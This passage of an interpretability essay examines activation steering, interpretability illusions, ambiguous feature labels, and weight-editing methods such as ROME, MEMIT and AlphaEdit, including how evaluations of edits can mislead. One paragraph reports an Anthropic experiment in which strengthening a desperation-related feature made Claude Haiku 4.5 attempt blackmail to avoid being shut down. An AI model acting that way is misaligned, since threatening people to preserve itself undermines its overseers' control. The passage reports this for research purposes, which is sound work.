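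The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out, as the team acknowledges. One reason is that an average of natural activations may not behave like any of the activations it averages. In the small network, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero at that point, so the network wouldn't classify it as A. Moving the steered activations there would cancel the effect through $u_3$, but it would also cancel the effect through $u_1$, which class A inputs actually use.

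Steering a feature that spans several layers can also produce an unnatural combination of strengths, even when the strength at each layer looks natural. In the earlier three-layer example, a strength of 2.25 is normal at layer 3, but it never occurs when the feature is absent at layer 2. An experimenter who compared each layer separately with its usual distribution would miss this.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

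Makelov and colleagues raised a related problem in 2023, warning that swapping activations along a learned direction can create an "interpretability illusion". For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 when a text has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the output, but it is 0 on all real texts. Copying either coordinate from one run to another has no effect on the output.

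Now let $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and copy the projection onto $v$ from a text with the property, (1, 0), to a text without it, (−1, 0). The difference between the two projections is $\sqrt 2$, so the edited activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes as if the network used the property to control it. The absurd hypothesis about gender and verbs succeeded in a similar way. Grant and colleagues point out that the edited activation is divergent by definition, because real inputs never move the second coordinate.

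In a published reply, Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the criticized method, argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers had trained and evaluated their directions.

I think both sides have a point. Suppose real texts give (1, 1) with the property and (−1, −1) without it, and later layers still read only the second coordinate. The vector $v$ then describes the property well, and swapping along it turns one natural activation into another. Later layers still ignore the first component of $v$, so finding an ignored component doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. The two cases differ in whether the component that later layers read also changes on real texts, which one can check without steering.

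### Two features called "green"

The same label can fit several features. A May 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described two CLT features, A and B, that were both active when a model read the question "What is the color of grass?" Both were most active on text about the colour green and mainly promoted words for green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but the answer didn't change when feature A was suppressed.

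The team found the difference by looking at which later features each one influences. They ranked these connections by a measure that combines the weights between two features with how often the features are active together. Feature B influences features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while feature A influences features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, as web pages do. The team therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

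"Green" is therefore an aggregate, much like total cholesterol. There are at least two ways to suppress it, and which one matters depends on the outcome, just as HDL and LDL affected different diseases. A description based only on the texts that activate a feature doesn't show this.

To see whether information about later features helps more generally, the team collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be the effective one, and scored the rank it gave to the correct feature:

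$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing among four candidates would give the correct feature an average rank of 2.5. An improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move its average rank from about 2.4 to about 2.1. The usual descriptions were only slightly better than guessing, and the extra information helped modestly. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 10 groups.

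The same problem came up with several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's researchers strengthened each one in a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Most of the features led to later features about discussing desperation, and strengthening them had no effect. One led to features about acting on desperation, and strengthening it made the model attempt blackmail.

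## Does editing weights in several layers change one stored fact?

Unlike steering, model editing changes a network's weights, so its effect lasts. Researchers mostly use it to replace facts. After an edit, a model that used to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" writes "Paris" instead. Several popular methods do this by changing the weights of five or six layers, and someone has to decide how to divide the change among them. People still call this editing a fact, as though the model stored the fact as a single item.

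### Causal tracing and ROME

To find out where language models hold facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. It compares three runs on the same prompt. In the clean run, the experimenter records every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject ("Space Needle"), which usually makes the model lose the answer. The last run has the same noise, but the experimenter copies one activation back from the clean run. That activation's indirect effect is

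$$P_{\text{noise, restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

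They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP computes a vector $k$ from its input and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which the key $k$ retrieves the value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter finds the average key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" in various contexts, and then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model say "Paris". The new matrix is

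$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

so other subjects with similar keys get part of the change too.

### Dividing the change among layers

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended ROME to edit thousands of facts at once across several layers. Their method, MEMIT, edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing to choose this range.

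Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector after the last layer in the range, $L$. For each fact, the experimenter uses gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced $h$. MEMIT then edits the layers in order. At layer $\ell$, it aims to make the MLP add

$$r_\ell = \frac{z - h}{L - \ell + 1}$$

which is the remaining difference divided by the number of layers left, counting the current one. After changing that layer's weights, the experimenter runs the model again to get the new $h$ and moves on to the next layer.

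The weight change at each layer is

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys of the facts to edit, the columns of $R$ are the matching vectors $r_\ell$, and $C_0$ stands for the keys of everything the layer should keep. This is a compromise between new and old facts, so a layer may add less than its share. Recomputing $h$ passes the shortfall on to the layers after it.

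Suppose there are three layers and the difference is a single number, 6. MEMIT's target at layer 1 is 6/3 = 2. The amounts it adds at the other two layers depend on how the first edit changes their outputs.

| How each later layer treats earlier additions | Added at layer 1 | Added at layer 2 | Added at layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes them on unchanged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplies them by 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
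| Halves them | 2 | 2.75 | 4.125 |

In every row, the difference after layer 3 is zero. If the later layers amplify, for example, the 2 added at layer 1 becomes 4.5 by layer 3, which leaves a difference of 1.5, and half of that is 0.75. Recomputing the difference avoids double counting, as it did for steering vectors calculated layer by layer. Adding 2 at each layer would give 9.5 instead of 6.

How the change is divided among the layers is an implementation choice. The procedure doesn't measure how the layers shared the original fact. Meng and colleagues spread the change evenly because earlier work suggested that edits are more robust when the weight changes are small. If the layers pass additions on unchanged, adding all 6 at layer 1 or all 6 at layer 3 would produce the same $h$.

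*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) calls the even division a critical design choice and notes that the formula scales the vector differently at each layer but doesn't change its direction. Crosscoder features often change direction from layer to layer. So even if a model did spread a fact over layers 3 to 8, MEMIT's vectors might not resemble the ones the model itself would write there.

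### Does tracing show where to edit?

If a model stores a fact at a particular layer, we might expect edits to work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

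$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

They then compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

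These percentages partly reflect how well ROME worked. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so scores at the other layers varied too little for tracing to predict much. The experiment therefore shows mainly that ROME can insert a false answer at almost any layer, even when tracing locates the fact elsewhere. The team also found little connection when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts or by their effects on similar subjects.

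Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing is more useful for other kinds of edit. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The last of these is closest to what tracing does. They also edited five layers at once, with MEMIT and with ordinary training, to match the five layers they restored together in tracing. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

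Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied ROME at a software package's default layer.

### Successful edits in random places

Comparing locations is fair only if the edit at each one is as good as possible. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how much this matters, using truthfulness rather than single facts, in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then steered the model by adding the average difference between the two to those heads' activations. With that method, the chosen heads worked far better than random sets of 16.

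Wang and Veitch then trained the edits to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. Training edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training them at all the heads. But trained edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, so the result is weak evidence that the chosen heads contain truthfulness. They also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as editing all the heads, though none of the five heads had stood out in the original search.

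These experiments restricted only where the edit wrote. Its strength could depend on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so a "single-head" edit may have used information from the others. This doesn't restore support for the original claim, because the strength of the edits at the chosen heads could also depend on all those outputs.

Wang and Veitch distinguish several meanings that localisation could have. In the weakest, truthfulness is "at" a location if an edit there can change it, so any successful edit proves the claim by definition. A much stronger meaning requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require this stronger meaning. There may be useful meanings in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that fits a location that does no better than a random one.

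### Do tracing and editing answer different questions?

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override the model's usual output. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong enough addition at one layer may outweigh it. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

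This is a reasonable defence of tracing, but it weakens the case for ROME as a test of where facts are stored. If an edit can override a fact from almost anywhere, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that layer 6 held the fact. The conjecture in the ROME paper would explain why many middle layers work equally well, but ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are outside the middle.

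Tracing doesn't establish where the fact is stored either. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to help recover the answer in a noisy run, but not that the model needs it in an ordinary run. Removing the activation would test more directly whether the model needs it, though self-repair could hide the loss.

### The same answer with different side effects

Even if we can't say where a fact is stored, "changing the fact" could still have well-defined effects. If so, two edits that produce the same new answer would also lead the model to give the same answers to paraphrases of the question and to questions about implied and unrelated facts.

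Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compare a refined version of ROME, which edits one layer, with MEMIT, which edits several. They made each edit on a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B, using a standard set of false facts. The edited models gave the new answer to the original question at almost the same rate, 87.7% of the time with ROME and 88.2% with MEMIT. When the team rephrased the question, MEMIT did better, with 55.7% compared with 49.1% for ROME.

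Implied facts are a harder test of an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for them, called RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their examples adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The edited model's answers should then also identify Prince as Carminowe's sibling and include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. They should still include Tyka Nelson among Prince's siblings.

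They counted only edits that had succeeded on the target sentence, and only test questions about facts the model had known beforehand. The table gives accuracy on GPT-2 XL. MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Combining the new fact with facts about the new answer | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
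| Reaching the new fact through another subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Leaving the subject's other facts alone | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

MEND does best on logical consequences and much worse on combining facts, so a successful edit to the target sentence doesn't determine what happens to the implied facts. The differences between ROME and MEMIT are small, and some may arise because each method succeeded on a different set of edits.

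RippleEdits is close to a test of causal abstraction, with a graph of facts as the high-level model. If the edit set the fact to a new value, the edited model's answers would match the consequences of that change in the graph. In the tests above, they matched less than 40% of the time.

The high-level intervention is sometimes ambiguous. In one example in the paper, Prince gains a sibling and his mother should stay the same. But one of the rules for generating the tests derives a person's mother from the mother of a newly added sibling. Both answers are sensible because "add a sibling" doesn't specify how the rest of the family should change, and no method of dividing an edit among layers could resolve that ambiguity.

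On three models, the old answer survived in only 20% to 27% of the ROME failures that the team examined. In the rest, the model declined to answer or wrote something wrong or unrelated. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights, beat ROME by 29 points on a Llama model. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

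### Changing the division

A stricter test of determinacy keeps the editing method the same and changes only how it divides the edit among layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. They first replaced the MLP output at a single layer with the output that MEMIT's formula gives for that layer. This raised the probability of the new answer to nearly 1 at the last layer in the range, but by less than 0.1 at the first layer.

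Part of this pattern comes from the test itself. With five layers, the formula gives the first layer one fifth of the full vector, while the last layer gets all of it if no earlier layer has contributed. In a real MEMIT edit, the layers' contributions combine, so a small share at the first layer isn't necessarily a fault.

When Li and colleagues used gradient descent to find a separate vector for each layer, editing any one layer in the range was enough to produce the new answer. They then edited the layers in order, computing a new vector at each. On Llama 3 8B, this took an average of 25 steps of gradient descent at layer 4, 11 at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6 and none after that. Nearly all of the editing therefore happened at two layers, whereas MEMIT would have spread it over five.

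The paper's method, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a vector for each. The paper applies BLUE to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a more recent method designed to protect other facts. The table shows results after 2,000 edits. Specificity is the share of questions about similar subjects on which the model still gives the right answer more probability.

| Model and method | Division | New answer preferred | Same on paraphrases | Specificity |
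| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | Even | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | Two layers | 99.7% | 96.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | Even | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | Two layers | 99.4% | 96.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | Even | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | Two layers | 99.8% | 97.1% | 75.2% |

In the first two comparisons, the edits agree closely on the target sentence but differ by 10 or 11 points on similar subjects. In the last, the division makes almost no difference. So the effect on other facts can depend on the division, to a degree that varies with the model and method. Li and colleagues took the figures for even division from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those edits, and BLUE also changes how the vectors are computed, so the gaps may not be due to the division alone.

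The difference can be divided in other ways. Li and colleagues also tested BLUE on PMET, which divides the remaining difference by the square root of the number of layers left. In the example with a difference of 6 and layers that pass additions on unchanged, PMET would add about 3.5, 1.8 and 0.7 at successive layers.

### Protecting other facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, limit side effects by restricting which weight changes are allowed. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$ such that, for any change $\Delta$,

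$$\Delta P K_0 = 0$$

Adding $\Delta P$ to $W$ therefore leaves the MLP's output for the sampled facts unchanged. In practice the output can change slightly, because AlphaEdit treats very small variation among the keys as zero.

To see what this guarantee covers, suppose keys have two coordinates, the fact to edit has the key (1, 1), and the protected sample contains only the key (1, 0). The edit must change the output for (1, 1) by $r$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, ROME's update and a projected update make this change in different ways.

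| Key | Change in output with ROME | Change with projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), the edited fact | $r$ | $r$ |
| (1, 0), a protected fact | $r/2$ | 0 |
| (0, 1), a fact outside the sample | $r/2$ | $r$ |

Both edits change the target exactly as intended, even though they change the same matrix in different ways. The projection leaves the sampled fact unchanged but doubles the disturbance to the other one. This may be one reason AlphaEdit's specificity still falls. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after 2,000 edits, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT.

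The protection also has limits that the original experiments didn't reach. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the main scores at 2,000 edits and then kept editing. By 5,000 edits, the four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time. At 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98% and Llama 3 8B at 69%, while the other two had not recovered. Nobody knows whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a quirk of the evaluation.

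AlphaEdit largely failed on Gemma 2 2B, where the new answer became more likely than the old one after only 45% of edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a rescaling step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP. AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that changes to the MLP's output are added directly to the residual stream, but Gemma 2 rescales them first. The same edit to an MLP can therefore change the residual stream differently in different models.

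### Testing edits in ordinary use

Most of these scores measure only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, which doesn't mean that the model will write it. Yang and colleagues found that six editing methods, which had scored around 96% in the usual tests, corrected a Llama 2 model's wrong answers only 38.5% of the time in realistic ones. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, and cut off its response at the correct length. An edited model might name the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then repeat the name over and over. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate fell from 95% to 48% when the researchers let the model's answer end naturally.

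Making many edits one after another gave worse results. After 1,000 such edits, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2% or less on all three models. Suresh and Hariharan also found incoherent text after AlphaEdit edits, even where the probability scores were excellent, though they couldn't rule out a fault in the published code.

### What can "the fact was edited" mean?

For single edits, "changing one stored fact" can reasonably mean that the model now gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers still need to say how they tested the answer, since a change in probabilities is not the same as a usable response.

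If "set the location to Paris" means giving the Space Needle's location a new value inside the model, then the model's other answers should change to match. RippleEdits shows that they often don't, and comparisons between methods show that successful edits affect other answers differently. By the standard of determinate effects, the phrase is therefore ambiguous for many of the outcomes people care about, even when it isn't for the target sentence.

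The evidence is weakest for the claim that the edit replaced the old fact where the model had stored it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examined how edited models produce their answers. After MEMIT edits to layers 4 to 8, the contributions of the MLPs in those layers barely differed from those in the original model, but the attention layers at 17 to 22 contributed far more to the answer than usual. ROME produced a similar pattern. This suggests that the edited model doesn't recall the new fact the way it recalled the old one.

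An experimenter could test how much the division of the change between layers matters by inserting the same fact with all the change at the first layer, all at the last, or spread evenly across the layers, and tuning the three edits until they give the new answer the same probability. Any differences on the RippleEdits questions would then come from how each edit produced that probability.
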